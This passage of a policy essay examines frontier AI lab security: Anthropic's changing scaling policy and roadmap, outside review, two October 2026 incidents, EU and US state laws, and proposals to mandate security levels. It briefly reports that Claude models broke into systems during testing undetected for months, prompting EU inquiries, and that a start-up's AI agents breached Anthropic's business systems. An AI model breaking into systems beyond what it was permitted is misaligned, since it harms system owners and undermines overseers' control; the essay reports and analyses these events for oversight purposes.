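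Anthropic has changed its commitments the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptably low. In May 2025, shortly before releasing its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic used the same version to narrow what "security" meant by excluding employees who could access the systems that process weights.

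Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy in February with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against states had been a condition for developing some future models, but is now mainly something Anthropic recommends to all developers and works towards through public goals. The policy's version history lists four further revisions by July, with the changes marked in each. Marking the changes is commendably open, but the revisions also show how easily a company can change a voluntary commitment.

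In return, outsiders get more information. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with target dates. In the October 2026 roadmap, it aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It recently added physical security to the list because it is building more of its own data centres. By January 2027, it also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

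Anthropic may develop the model most worth stealing before it has finished strengthening the systems that hold it. The company thinks AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before the deadline for the security improvements. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the examples it gives don't include those improvements.

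### Who checks those promises?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows outsiders to review the company's risk reports and sets rules for choosing the reviewers and giving them access. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested a review of the August report but didn't. The company's employees, board and trust can read the unredacted roadmap, but they are all part of Anthropic's own governance.

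Internal checks have failed before. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress notes that the first of the break-ins Claude models committed during testing went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepted that its operational security had failed and said it planned an independent review with METR. This is a useful step, but a review that a company arranges after an incident can't replace regular inspection.

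### Two incidents in October 2026

Two incidents that autumn show how much an attacker might learn without touching the weights.

On October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng, a Chinese news site. The charge remains unproven, and a recorder alone wouldn't show who wanted the recordings. If someone did record those meetings, limits on outgoing data would not have prevented it.

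The other incident involved Cathedral, a security start-up, which said its AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards for security research.

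Both sides' central claims could be true. Salary records and model weights should be on separate systems, and Anthropic seems to have kept them apart. But an attacker who can read internal messages can learn who has access to the weights, who is unhappy at work and which supplier has weak security. A state planning a larger operation would value that information. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights directly, but it suggests that an outsider could learn enough to approach the right person.

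OpenAI and Anthropic already treat espionage as a serious threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for a team that watches for risks among its staff. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that states or competitors might pressure employees.

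### What the law requires

The laws in the table mostly require a company to publish a plan, follow it and report serious failures. None of them sets a specific security level such as SL3.

| Law | Duties that bear on security | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the machines that hold them | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights; incident reports within 15 days | The state attorney general, who can sue |
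| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The state, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Duties similar to California's; a yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditors |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, explains how to comply. Companies that follow it name the attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out sophisticated insiders, so the Commission may have to decide how much protection against insiders is enough.

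The American laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a company to describe how it secures its weights, and the state can act if the description is false, but the company largely chooses what to promise. The law counts a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. If a government stole a model and used it quietly, the company might never have to report the theft. The legislation Anthropic (2026) proposed in June 2026 would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical incident. That is a better rule, because officials need to know about a theft before someone gets hurt.

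Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who could inspect internal systems would answer the objection Anthropic made to RAND. But if the audit tests only whether a company kept its promises, one that promised little could pass easily. A useful audit would also assess which class of attacker the company could stop.

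The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their own agents during testing. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model on sale but not the earlier tests in which it broke into someone's computer.

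### Do the rules arrive too late?

That dispute is a good test of a broader claim by Batzolis and colleagues. They argue that regulators collect most of their evidence around the time a company releases a model, although the decisions that matter most for security come earlier. By release, poisoned data or corrupted rankings may already have shaped the weights, and a company can meet every later requirement without anyone having checked the earlier decisions.

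To support this, they mapped rules from the EU AI Act, a NIST framework and an international management standard onto the stages of a model's life cycle. They sorted 33 provisions into those that shape decisions, such as the choice of training data, and those that produce evidence, such as documents and logs. Ten of the 11 provisions for the data and model stages shape decisions. All 22 for later stages produce evidence.

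The categories make this split almost inevitable. Batzolis and colleagues define decision-shaping rules using examples that occur early, such as choosing data and deciding how to align the model, while incident reports and conformity checks naturally come later. They acknowledge that other analysts might assign some provisions to different stages.

Their claim that enforcement is absent from the early stages is overstated. Their own mapping places the EU's requirement for a summary of training data in the first stage, and the Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models that ignore it. California's rule on unreleased weights also applies before release. But both rules require developers only to provide descriptions. Neither requires an outsider to confirm that the data was clean or that the weights were secure during training.

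The strongest support for the claim comes from models that are never sold. As thezvi describes, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model somewhat more capable than the best one it offered to customers. An internal model can write code, run experiments and help train its successor, and it is at least as attractive to a thief as a released one. Rules that begin when customers get access would not cover it. Batzolis and colleagues are therefore largely right about who verifies the early decisions, although their count of provisions is weak evidence for their claim.

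### Should governments require stronger security?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks. She thinks they could do much more and that governments should require it. There is a good economic reason for such a requirement. A company pays the full cost of its security, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. A company that spends more than its rivals may also fall behind them, and a rule that applied to everyone would reduce that disadvantage.

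Delay is probably the drawback that companies fear most. In late November, Anthropic postponed a new model by six weeks to develop stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. This shows that a leading company can tolerate a delay of some weeks, but not that it could work under SL5 rules every day.

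Anthropic has begun to study how much productivity it would lose under extreme security. It built a prototype of its main research systems under those conditions and ran real workloads there. The roadmap gives no figure for the loss. The prototype mostly left out physical security, so the full loss would be higher. After early discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that tighter security could cost the companies heavily.

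Strict security can also make the companies harder to scrutinise. Every outside researcher with deep access to a model is another person whom a spy could bribe or impersonate, so a company under pressure to protect its weights has a convenient reason to keep critics out. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them and how they would stay independent. Legislators would also have to decide how to treat open-weight models, because a rule that weights must stay secret once a model is dangerous enough would in effect ban publishing such a model. They should decide that question separately rather than let a security standard settle it by accident.

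Companies need government help with some threats, whatever the law requires. They can hire former intelligence officers, but they can't collect foreign intelligence or investigate an applicant's links to another state as thoroughly as a government can. Officials could warn companies about planned attacks, test their defences with the skills of a state attacker, and help vet the few people who handle model weights. But an agency with this much access could also use it to influence what a company builds or to learn about its customers. A law should therefore limit what the agency may see and keep, and assign inspections to a separate body.

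Governments could first require the largest developers to prove to an inspector with full access that they meet SL3. The companies may already be close to it, so this should slow them much less than moving to isolated networks. The inspector could give regulators the details and publish only the result. Governments could then require SL4 before anyone, including the developer itself, uses a model that automates much of AI research. Requiring SL5 by law would be premature while its standard is still a draft with major open questions, but governments could start now on the vetting and secure sites it would need.
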